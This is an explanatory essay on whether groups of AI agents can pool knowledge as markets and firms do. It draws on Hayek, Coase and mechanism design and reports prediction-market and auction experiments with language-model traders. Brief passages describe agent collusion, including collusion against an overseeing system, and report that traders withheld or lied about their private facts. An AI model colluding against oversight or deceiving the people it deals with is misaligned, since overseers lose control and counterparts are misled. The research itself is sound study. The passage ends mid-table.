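# Whether interacting AI agents can replicate the collective intelligence of markets, firms and organisations

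## How markets, firms and groups use scattered knowledge

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach results that none of its members could reach alone. Human societies get much of it from institutions such as markets, firms and committees. Wheat traders arrive at a price although none of them has seen every field, and a company builds aircraft that no single employee could design. Researchers and companies now put AI agents into similar arrangements, where they trade, set prices, hold discussions and divide up software projects. It is still unclear whether these arrangements can do for AI agents what they do for people.

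An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that runs in a loop with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so it can act as well as answer. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Much of the economics of institutions depends on whether participants share a goal. Fifty agents working on one project for a firm have one principal and, if all goes well, one goal, whereas fifty agents sent into the same online market by different shoppers have goals that partly conflict.

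### Prices and the knowledge that nobody holds in full

The classic account of how a market uses scattered knowledge is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). No single mind has all the facts about resources and wants, though Hayek granted that a mind that had them could work out the best use of everything by logic alone. The facts are scattered among many people, and many are short-lived, such as that a machine is standing idle, a worker has an unused skill, or a steamer is about to sail half empty. Economists use the term "private information" for facts like these, which one participant holds and the others do not. Sending them all to a central office is hard because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter most for the decision at hand.

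In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails. The few people who know about it directly act first, and the price of tin rises. A can-maker on another continent needs to see only the higher price to use less tin where he can or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer and more expensive, so its users cut back too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction. Hardly any of them know whether the cause was a new use or a lost mine, but they don't need to, because they should respond the same way in either case.

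The price of tin both condenses many facts into one number and gives each user a reason to act on that number, since tin now costs him more. Hayek did not think that markets do this perfectly. He expected the mechanism to work less well as prices grow more rigid, and he thought that economists misjudged it by comparing it with a textbook equilibrium in which nearly everyone already knows nearly everything.

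Hayek also argued that the case for decentralised planning depends mainly on whether it is easier to bring all the dispersed knowledge to one authority or to give each individual the little extra knowledge he needs to fit his plans to everyone else's. He had no doubt that the second was easier for human beings. But a language model can read a long stack of documents in moments, and a principal can copy the same files to every agent it runs. Where someone can give one agent all the facts, a group of agents needs some other justification. Experiments on groups therefore need a single-agent baseline, which is the result of one agent given the same task and, where possible, the same information and budget as the group. Without this baseline, they cannot show whether using a group improved the result.

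### The planning debate and the problem of honest reports

Hayek was joining a debate over central planning that Ludwig von Mises had started 25 years earlier. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns all the means of production. Consumers there can still swap their rations, and if they exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, officials cannot sensibly pretend that the rate is three. But nobody buys or sells machines, so machines have no money price, and without prices a planner cannot compare the costs of two ways of making the same thing.

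The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could imitate a market. In his scheme, as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes it, the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets their prices, raising them to end shortages. Managers take those prices as given, keep costs down, and choose their output so that the cost of one more unit equals its price. Hayek's objections were practical. Jacek Kochanowicz, who openly sides with Mises in his 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, lists two of them: who would check the managers' calculations, and what would stop the managers from cheating?

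In a group of AI agents, the counterpart of Lange's board is a central coordinator, one agent that assigns work or allocates resources for all the others. The old dispute carries over fairly directly, including the part that economists of the time could not settle. According to *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007), price theory could show that free markets allocate resources efficiently under some conditions, but not that a command economy would do worse. The theory lacked an account of incentives, and Leonid Hurwicz supplied the central idea for one in 1972.

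Hurwicz asked why people would truthfully report their private information to a planner or a trading partner. A procedure is incentive compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly when the others do too. Many procedures that look fair are not incentive compatible, and Myerson gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the only possible buyer. Each side's two values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is $0 earns more on average by claiming $80. Telling the truth earns the seller $10 half the time and $50 the other half, an average of $30. Claiming $80 loses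 the sale to the $20 buyer but earns $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45.

If the seller always claims $80 and the buyer stays honest, neither can gain by changing strategy. But a seller who values the object at $0 then never trades with a buyer who values it at $20, even though both would gain from a trade. The loss can be measured by realised gains, the value that completed trades create as a share of the most available, a measure that suits trading experiments in general. With honest reports, trade creates an average of $35 of value per meeting, which is the most available. With the lying seller it creates $30, so realised gains are 86 per cent.

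Myerson then works out the best plan that treats both sides alike and still makes honesty worthwhile. A $0 seller and a $20 buyer trade at $20, and an $80 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $80, but the mediator allows each of these sales only five times in six. Because these refusals reduce the gain from bluffing, a truthful $0 seller now expects $33.33, exactly as much as a liar would get. The mediator therefore blocks a worthwhile sale in one meeting out of twelve, which leaves realised gains at about 95 per cent of the possible total. The plan also depends on secrecy, because a $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would go back to lying.

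The mediator does not cause the missing 5 per cent. Economists have proved a general result, the revelation principle, that a trustworthy mediator who receives honest reports can reproduce whatever rational people achieve in equilibrium under any institution. The limit on honest mediation therefore applies to every form of haggling, and replacing the two parties with shrewder negotiators, human or artificial, does not raise it. Hurwicz's own result was broader. As Ledyard restates it in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, in some exchange economies every decentralised procedure that picks efficient outcomes and lets people decline to trade gives someone a reason to distort the information they provide.

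All of this assumes that the participants want different things. For the opposite case, Pratt and Zeckhauser point to the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published in 1972. Team members who share one objective have no reason to mislead each other, so only the limits and costs of communication keep them from the best joint result. Two people seldom share an objective that completely. AI agents might, because a designer can give several of them exactly the same goal, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. This could make it easier for a group of agents to work together than for a human organisation. However, the theory of teams assumes a shared goal, and identical instructions may not produce one in practice.

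### Why firms exist

Managers coordinate much of the work inside companies by giving orders, which is puzzling if prices coordinate people so well. Coordination here means fitting separate decisions together so that the joint result is good. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a workman moves from department Y to department X because he is told to, not because relative prices have changed. Economists who thought planning unnecessary had overlooked how much of it happens inside firms. Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, recalled that many Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run Russia's economy as one big factory was impossible, even though the West also had factories, some of them extremely large.

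His explanation was that using a market involves what economists now call transaction costs. Somebody has to find a partner, discover prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the work and settle disputes. An employment contract replaces a long series of deals with a single one, under which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is most useful when the employer cannot yet say what the job will be. A manufacturer may be sure of needing an engineer next spring but not know which machine will need repair, and writing a contract to cover every possibility would take longer than doing the repairs.

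Coase argued that a single firm does not take over the whole economy because the costs of organising rise as a firm grows. Its manager has more to keep track of and starts putting people and machines to poorer uses, especially when the firm's activities are far apart or unlike each other, or when prices change often. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside it would cost as much as using the open market or organising the transaction in another firm. The overstretched manager has much the same trouble as Hayek's central planner, on a smaller scale. Coase called the firm a "little planned society" and relied on competition to produce the right mixture of planning and trading.

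A designer of agent groups faces Coase's choice when deciding between a central coordinator that assigns tasks and an auction in which agents bid for them. Lower search and negotiation costs would favour the auction, but if AI also lowers the cost of managing a large staff, the advantage could shift to the coordinator. The common claim that AI lowers transaction costs is therefore not enough to predict which arrangement will win.

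### When averaging many judgements helps

Some groups use neither prices nor orders. They collect everyone's opinion and take the average, and under the right conditions this works remarkably well.

Let n judges estimate the same quantity, say a company's sales next year. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors are zero on average and have variance s², so that s is the typical size of one judge's error, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms equal to s² and n(n − 1) terms equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

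[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As more judges join, the term containing n shrinks, but the standalone r stays the same. Each error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the judges share, with variance rs², and a part specific to that judge, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging cancels the individual parts against each other and leaves the shared part unchanged.

If the errors of a hundred judges are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance of their mean is s²/100, and its typical error is a tenth of a single judge's. If r = 0.6, the variance is 0.604s², which is higher than the 0.5s² for two judges with uncorrelated errors. The hundred are then only as accurate as about 1.66 independent judges, and a million would be only as accurate as 1.67. The group's typical error is only 22 per cent smaller than that of one member. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the benefit of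 adding judges. At r = 0.1, a hundred judges are about as accurate as nine independent ones.

Correlated errors are a serious problem for AI agents, which often run on the same few models. These are mistakes that several agents make together because they share a model, a prompt or data. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of agent networks. A hundred copies of one model may provide barely more evidence than a single copy. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, two equally accurate models with unrelated errors would together be more accurate than all hundred. The 0.6 is only an illustration. The true figure will vary with the model and the task, and has to be measured.

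Averaging has two further limits that don't depend on r. If all the judges are biased upward by the same amount, so is the average. A plain average also counts everyone equally, so when one judge knows the answer and ninety-nine are guessing, the right answer gets only a hundredth of the weight. A market can give the informed person more influence, because a trader who knows something can buy more than the others do. A discussion can do the same if the member who knows something speaks up and the rest listen.

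### Three tests, and three ways to fail

Hayek, Coase and the arithmetic of averaging describe different achievements, and it helps to test for them separately.

| Test | What the group has to do | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling information | Combine private information so that a price or group decision reflects all of it | The answer of someone who has all the facts |
| Allocating scarce things | Get goods, road space or computing time to those who can use them best | The largest total gain available |
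| Producing by division of labour | Split a job into parts, do them and fit them together | One agent with the same task and budget |

Economists call this kind of pooling information aggregation. A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. The tin users allocate tin sensibly while learning almost nothing about why it is scarce. A jury might combine its evidence perfectly without having to allocate anything. A software team can divide its work well among specialists and still ship a product with a flaw that one of them knew about but did not mention.

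When a group of AI agents fails, the cause may be the agents' goals or how well they pursue them. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether cooperation among them is desirable.

Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the failure of agents with a clear common objective to align their behaviour to achieve it. Agents have a common objective in this sense if they win or lose together, as team-mates do, but not if they are competing for the same prize. The term also covers agents whose goals differ a little but are largely compatible, such as two cars that are both trying to avoid a crash. In their own driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following the Indian convention.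 Either convention works if everybody follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

Conflict is a failure among agents whose goals partly diverge. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars, the ruin of common fishing grounds, and Myerson's example of a seller who values an item at $0 but fails to trade with a buyer who values it at $20. An AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later causes the same kind of failure on a small scale.

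Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, typically because it harms outsiders. The standard example is sellers who jointly keep prices high. They can do this without meeting secretly, since pricing software can learn that high prices are profitable even if its developers never intended that outcome. Agents with identical goals can also collude, for instance against a system that is supposed to oversee them.

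Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these failures come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at pursuing.

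## AI traders pooling private information in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade a share that pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the sum is £1, a price of 60p amounts to a forecast that the event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. Such a market can cleanly test whether AI agents can pool private information, because an experimenter can split the evidence among the traders and see how close the final price comes to the truth. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran this test in 1,772 markets in January 2026, each with three language models as traders.

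The agents bet on whether a company's profits next quarter would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No. Every agent knew the rule connecting the facts to the answer and knew which facts each trader had seen, but no agent saw all three. Anyone who saw all three could have answered at once, so a wrong final price suggests that the agents failed to learn from each other, not that the question was hard. The agents' task was harder than that of the tin users in Hayek's example, who could respond correctly to a higher price without knowing its cause. The agents had to infer from the price what other traders had seen.

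The puzzle had four versions, from Easy to Very Hard. The agents took turns in a fixed order over three, six or nine rounds. The markets also differed in opening price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and in whether agents could post public comments. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit either in the current round or over the whole market. Twelve teams played every combination at least once. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The weakest model was gemma3:4b, which is small enough to run on a local computer, and the strongest were GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

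### Why a trader should move the price to its own belief

On an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller. Galanis used an automated market maker instead, a program that is always ready to trade and computes its price from a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold Y Yes shares and N No shares, the price of a Yes share is

e^(0.01Y) / (e^(0.01Y) + e^(0.01N))

Buying Yes shares pushes this price up, so each share costs slightly more than the last. Adding up those costs gives the profit of a trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁. In pounds, it is 100 × ln(p₁/p₀) if the answer is Yes and 100 × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is No, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 means buying about 110 shares for £69. The trader gains £41 if the answer is Yes and loses the £69 if it is No.

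Now suppose that the trader thinks Yes has probability q. The expected profit is

100 × [q ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

The slope of this expression in p₁ is proportional to q/p₁ − (1 − q)/(1 − p₁), which is positive while p₁ is below q, zero at q and negative above it. A trader who considers only the current round therefore maximises expected profit by moving the price to q. The starting price affects how much the trader earns but not the best stopping point. With q = 0.75 and a starting price of 0.5, the trader earns £13 on average by stopping at 0.75, £8 by stopping at 0.6 and £4 by stopping at 0.9.

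*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if the expected score is highest when the forecaster announces the true expected value. The market version also requires, according to *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014), that the trader is risk-neutral, has enough money, and does not change its belief because of the market's current price. Money was hardly a limit here, since each agent's £1,000 could push the price from 0.5 to above 0.9999. The agents had good reason to learn from earlier prices, but they could do that before choosing a trade, so q is the belief they held afterwards. Each prompt also listed how far various trades would move the price, which spared the models most of the arithmetic.

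### Two of the puzzles worked by hand

Suppose that every trader looks only at the current round, and that all of them know this. In the Hard version, each trader sees one of three facts, and Yes shares pay only if all three are Yes. In this example, they are. Trader 1 sees that fact 1 is Yes. The other two facts are both Yes with probability 1/4, so trader 1 moves the price to 1/4. Trader 1 would have moved it to 0 after seeing a No, so everyone can now infer that fact 1 is Yes. Trader 2 sees that fact 2 is Yes, is unsure only about fact 3, and moves the price to 1/2. Trader 3 sees that fact 3 is Yes and moves the price to 1.

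In the Very Hard version, each trader sees the other two traders' facts but not their own, and Yes shares pay only if exactly two facts are Yes. All three are Yes, so the correct price is 0. Trader 1 sees that facts 2 and 3 are Yes, so the shares pay only if fact 1 is No, and trader 1 sets the price at 1/2. The others learn little from this, because trader 1 would also have chosen 1/2 after seeing one Yes and one No. Trader 1 would have set the price at 0 after seeing two Nos, so everyone knows that facts 2 and 3 are not both No.

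Trader 2 sees that facts 1 and 3 are Yes but does not know fact 2, and so leaves the price at 1/2. Trader 3 sees that facts 1 and 2 are Yes and can work out fact 3 from the unchanged price. If fact 3 were No, trader 2 would have known that fact 2 was Yes, because trader 1's price had ruled out facts 2 and 3 both being No. Trader 2 would then have been certain that exactly two facts were Yes and would have moved the price to 1. Trader 2 left it at 1/2, so fact 3 must be Yes, and trader 3 moves the price to 0.

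Galanis reaches the same sequence of 1/2, 1/2, 0 by eliminating the combinations of facts that each trade rules out. The puzzle is a disguised version of an old one about three girls in red hats, each of whom can see only the other two hats. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first two girls say in turn that they do not know their own hat's colour, and the third can then work out that hers is red. The models described the hat puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it in a separate session, but none of them appears to have recognised it while trading.

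| Version | Yes shares pay if | The three facts | Prices under correct reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | At least two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 3/4, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 1/4, 1/2, 0 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1/4, 1/2, 1 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Medium is easier than Hard because trader 3 sees a No, which settles the answer whatever the others know.

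### Why theory predicts success in all four

For some shares, the market price fails to combine traders' private information even when the traders reason perfectly. Suppose two traders each privately see a different toss of a fair coin, and a share pays £1 if the tosses match. Whichever side a trader sees, the chance of a match is still 1/2, so both traders value the share at £0.50. Their trading therefore reveals nothing about what they saw, and the price stays at £0.50 even though their combined information would show whether the tosses match.

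A share with this flaw is non-separable. For some prior probabilities, every trader expects the share to be worth the same price whatever they have seen, even though its true value differs from that price in at least one possible state of the world. All other shares are separable. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) explains that traders agree on the value of separable shares only when that value reflects their pooled information. It also gives an example of two shares that are non-separable on their own but separable as a pair, so a market designer can sometimes fix the problem by adding another share.

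The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that the price of a separable share ends up reflecting everyone's information in every Nash equilibrium, where no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. This holds for any opening price, whether traders plan ahead or barely consider the future. Roughly, if the price were stuck at a wrong value, at least one trader would have information pointing to another value and could expect to profit by trading on it.

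Ostrovsky also gave a test for separability. Each trader is assigned a number that depends on what that trader has seen. The share is separable if, for every price between 0 and 1, the numbers can be chosen so that their total is positive whenever the share pays and negative whenever it doesn't. For the Very Hard version, Galanis uses −1 for a trader who sees two Yeses, 4 for one who sees a Yes and a No, and −10 for one who sees two Nos. The total is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 if exactly two of the three facts are Yes, which is when the share pays. Otherwise the total is negative, at −3 if all three are Yes, 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 if only one is, and −30 if none is.

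Such a vote rules out a stuck price. If every trader expected the share to be worth its price, the gap between value and price would average zero whatever a trader had seen. The gap multiplied by that trader's number would also average zero, and so would the sum of these products over all three traders. But that sum is the gap times the total vote, which is positive in every state, so its average cannot be zero.

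All four versions pass the test, so the theorem predicts that difficulty should make no difference. However, the theorem assumes unlimited rounds and faultless reasoning, and these markets lasted at most nine rounds. This limit is probably not a serious problem, since three rounds are enough when everyone reasons correctly and looks only at the current round.

### How the agents did

The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in the Hard version and 0.5 in the Very Hard version, which is no better than a coin toss. However, only about 69 per cent of the Easy and Medium markets finished within 0.1 of the truth. In the Medium version, 15 per cent finished more than 0.9 away from it, which means they gave the wrong outcome a probability above 0.9.

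In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with newer and stronger models from three companies. One team consisted only of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, another only of GPT-5.4 agents and a third only of Claude Opus 4.6 agents, while a fourth team had one agent from each model.

| Version | Within 0.1 of the truth, January | Within 0.1, April | More than 0.9 away, January | More than 0.9 away, April |
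| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models did better in the first three versions but not in the Very Hard one. There they were confidently wrong much less often, but 66 per cent of their markets ended close to 0.5, compared with 38 per cent in January. The four most capable January teams had already shown the same pattern, with 56 per cent of their Very Hard markets ending near 0.5. Galanis concludes that the more capable models were undecided where weaker ones had been confidently wrong. Traders lose less money this way, but an observer still can't learn the answer from the price.

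Galanis attributes the indecision to difficulty in reasoning about what others know. Another possible explanation is that an agent that stops at 0.5 can do this reasoning but doubts that the agent before it did. If trader 2 ignores trader 1's price, trader 2 will choose 1/2 whether fact 3 is Yes or No, so trader 3 can learn nothing from trader 2's price. The final price is the same under both explanations. Replacing trader 2 with a program that trades perfectly, and telling trader 3 so, would distinguish them. The April models are no longer the strongest available, so the ceiling may have changed since.

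Some of the success in the Hard version was probably luck. The weakest January teams' prices drifted towards about 0.75 in both the Hard and the Very Hard markets, although the answer was Yes in one and No in the other. Across the January markets, teams that scored higher on a general index of model ability had smaller average errors. This was almost entirely because they avoided very large errors, and ability had no detectable effect on the error in the median market.

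If the traders had reasoned correctly, each would have made £25 on average from the market maker. Instead, they lost £46 on average. Trader 3 gained about £20, while trader 1 lost £58 and trader 2 lost £100. An agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own ability score and fell by about £11 for each point of its team's average score. More capable traders therefore did better, but the final price was still often wrong.

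### Talk, time and advice

Public comments, longer markets and instructions to plan ahead all failed to improve accuracy. The theorem predicts these results, but only for markets that already reach the right price, and accuracy in the Very Hard version had plenty of room to improve. Any two traders there can together see all three facts, so one honest and credible comment would have been enough for the next trader to solve the puzzle. Galanis calculated how large an effect the experiment could have detected, and if comments had corrected the Very Hard markets, the improvement should have shown up in the overall average. The result for planning ahead is also informative in the Very Hard version, but not in the Hard version, where the experiment could not have detected an effect even if planning had eliminated the typical market's error.

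One reason talk did not help is that the agents held information back. Their private notes averaged 84 words, while their public comments averaged 40. Gemini 3 Flash classified each comment by whether the trader revealed its private fact, withheld it or lied about it. Traders withheld or lied more often in the three harder versions than in the Easy one.

A trader who will trade again has a reason to keep quiet, so some of this could be shrewd. The timing suggests otherwise. The agents became more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which are the three lengths that a market could have, even when the prompt said that the market would last nine rounds. Traders 1 and 2 were hardly more candid than usual on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer cost them anything. A trader who planned backwards from the end would have done the reverse. (Talk among agents who want the same result is a different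 matter, and a later section takes it up.)

The opening price made no difference on average. But in the Very Hard version, some of the worst failures were in markets that opened on the correct side of 0.5, which a theory that assumes traders make no mistakes cannot explain.

Galanis then ran 1,728 new markets in which the same models first read a summary of the earlier ones. Accuracy did not improve, and the agents became more secretive, with the gap in length between private notes and public comments growing by about 15 words. This is a weak test of whether agents can learn from experience. The summary contained general findings, such as that the third trader earns the most and that complex markets are less accurate. It contained no record of an agent's own mistakes and no hint about how to interpret another trader's price. It also included the finding that public comments had no effect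 on accuracy, so the agents had little reason to write useful ones.

### Human traders and other artificial markets

No people traded in these markets, so any comparison with humans is indirect. In one of the first laboratory studies, as Galanis summarises it, Plott and Sunder (1988) found that human markets pooled private information when traders could buy a separate claim on every possible state of the world, but not in some other conditions. That fits Ostrovsky's theory, because a share that pays in only one state is always separable. Page and Siemroth (2021) analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices incorporated almost all public information but less than half of the private information. Human markets therefore also pool private information imperfectly, and the January agents may not have done much worse.

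People also struggle with the reasoning that the Very Hard version demands. In a laboratory version of the hats puzzle, Weber (2001) found that almost everyone solved the simplest case, but success fell considerably as the number of steps grew. Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93 per cent of subjects act rationally, but only 22 per cent can be relied on to reason through four levels of what others think. Galanis sees a similar limit in the AI agents, at about two levels.

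Other experiments have tested whether AI traders produce bubbles. Henning and colleagues (2025) put language models in a classic laboratory market where people reliably push the price far above the asset's fundamental value. The models kept the price near that value and behaved, in the researchers' phrase, like textbook-rational traders. Saxena and colleagues (2026) saw behaviour ranging from agreement on the fundamental value to speculative bubbles, with advanced models adapting to weaker ones and exploiting them. In the usual bubble experiment, every trader knows what the asset will pay and can work out its value alone. An agent can price such an asset well and still fail to infer what another trader has seen, so Henning and colleagues' result does not contradict the failures in the Very Hard markets.

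### Facts that cost nothing

Galanis gave every trader its facts for free, whereas real traders pay for theirs in salaries or computing time. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when information is costly, prices have to stay inaccurate enough for research to be worth its cost. If prices reflected all information, a trader who had paid for research would do no better than one who only looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would have no information to reflect.

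A subsidised market maker weakens the paradox but does not remove it. In the Easy version with an opening price of 0.5, the market maker pays the traders a total of 100 × ln 2, or about £69, if the price ends at the truth. When the facts are free and each trader trades once, trader 1 can expect £13 of this, trader 2 £22 and trader 3 £35. Later traders earn more because they can infer the earlier traders' facts from the price and add their own.

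If each fact costs £20 to discover, trader 1 does better not to look, because the information is worth only £13 to it. Traders 2 and 3 in turn face the same price of 0.5 and the same £13 value, so they don't look either. The price stays at 0.5, even though the £69 on offer would cover the £60 cost of discovering all three facts.

Evidence from other markets is consistent with this. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026), cited by Galanis, show that markets become more accurate as information gets cheaper, while Weller (2018) found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much information traders gather. AI agents could have both effects. They may make research cheaper, but if they quickly copy whatever a price reveals, they would also leave less profit for whoever did the research.

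### Taking the median of many forecasts

A simpler way to combine what several agents know is to ask each for a forecast and take the median, without any trading. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, forecast real events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters, and on yes/no questions Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. To keep the comparison fair, it picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer.

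When the answer to a question is Yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. The same formula gives the profit in Galanis's markets for moving the price from p to b. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, as if the bots had traded against the professionals' price and lost 26 pence per question. This difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p-value = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer 2026 round.

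In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus found that the two best bots together did better than the best bot alone. Teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger ones did worse. In the summer round, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Adding weak bots lowers the median's score, and adding good ones helps little if their errors are correlated. Correlated errors are likely here because the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey in the spring all used GPT-5.2 or one of its successors, and nine used GPT-5.4.

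Taking the median forecast works well when agents share most of their evidence, as bots that search the same news do, but badly when each agent holds a different piece. If Galanis's traders had each made a forecast from their own facts alone, the median would have given the correct outcome a probability of 0.75 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.25 in the Hard version and 0.5 in the Very Hard version. The typical market of January 2026 beat the median in the first three versions but only equalled it in the Very Hard version. Because 30 per cent of the Very Hard markets ended with almost all the probability on the wrong answer, traders in that version would have done better on average by reporting the median instead of trading.

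## AI buyers and sellers in auctions and bargaining

The traders in Galanis's markets were betting on a fact, but most markets exist to trade goods, and they work well when the goods reach the people who value them most. Economists have often studied this with the double auction, in which buyers name bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask.

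An invented market shows what a double auction has to achieve. Three buyers want one unit each and value it at $90, $70 and $50. Three sellers can supply one unit each, at costs of $20, $40 and $60. Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides that gain between them. The total gain is highest, at $100, when the $90 and $70 buyers buy from the $20 and $40 sellers. The other two should not trade, because supplying a unit at a cost of $60 to someone who values it at $50 would waste $10. At any single price between $50 and $60, only the right four traders want to trade. Reaching this outcome is difficult because each trader knows only their own value or cost.

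### Students, and programs that bid at random

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether people could find such a price. He divided students into buyers and sellers and gave each a card with a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The market closed after five to ten minutes, then reopened with the same cards.

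In the first market, supply and demand predicted a price of $2.00. Trades averaged $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, although the cards would have allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25. Prices in most of the other markets also moved towards their predicted levels. The prediction failed most clearly when Smith let only sellers call out prices. After a first period of expensive trades, buyers refused high offers, and prices stayed below the predicted level until he let buyers make bids again. Smith concluded that even a small market tends towards the competitive price if every bid, offer and trade is public and the traders do not collude (a later section covers price fixing among AI sellers).

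A market can capture nearly all the available gains from trade even when its traders do not pursue profit. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that had no strategy or memory. The only restriction was that the programs could not trade at a loss. As Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. Six such buyers and six such sellers captured about 99 per cent of the available gains, the same as business students trading under the same conditions.

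Sunder's explanation is that the auction's rules prevent most of the expensive mistakes by making larger losses less likely. In the invented market, $20 is lost if the $50 buyer gets a unit instead of the $70 buyer. This is unlikely because the highest bid wins, and a random bid from someone with a low value is usually low. A buyer with a value of $69 would displace the $70 buyer much more often, but each time the loss would be only $1.

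This seems to imply that a market's performance depends mostly on its rules and little on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses is a restriction on how traders behave, not a market rule. An exchange can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but it cannot stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because only the buyers know that value. The random programs captured nearly all the gains only when this restriction applied. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the programs found the competitive price, because the typical spread of prices within a period was about five times as large as in markets with people.

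A second criticism is that Gode and Sunder's market cancelled all outstanding offers after every trade, so traders who had asked for too much could draw a new random price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. On average, traders realised 91 per cent of the possible gains with it and 50 per cent without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that learning improves efficiency sharply when traders cannot quote again, and slightly reduces it when they can. Good rules can therefore make up for poor traders, but largely by giving them many chances to correct a bad price.

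### What happens when AI agents see each other's limits

An agent that bargains for someone needs to be told that person's limit, such as the most they would pay. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded goods for the company's employees, depended on such instructions. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the other side's agent should see the limit too, testing ten language models in double auctions, barter and haggling over one item. Each agent was told to maximise its own gain. In most runs, all the agents in a market were copies of one model.

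Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, like the invented market, and each agent submitted one sealed price. A program ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and paired them in that order. The pairs traded in turn at the midpoint of their bid and ask, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below its ask. As in Gode and Sunder's markets, agents could not submit a price that would lose them money. At the lowest level of disclosure, an agent saw only its own value or cost. At the middle level, it also saw how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but not the other agents' numbers. At full disclosure, it saw all six values and costs.

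The barter setting had the same three levels, with rankings of how much the other agent valued each resource. The table gives realised gains for some of the models.

| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Full disclosure |
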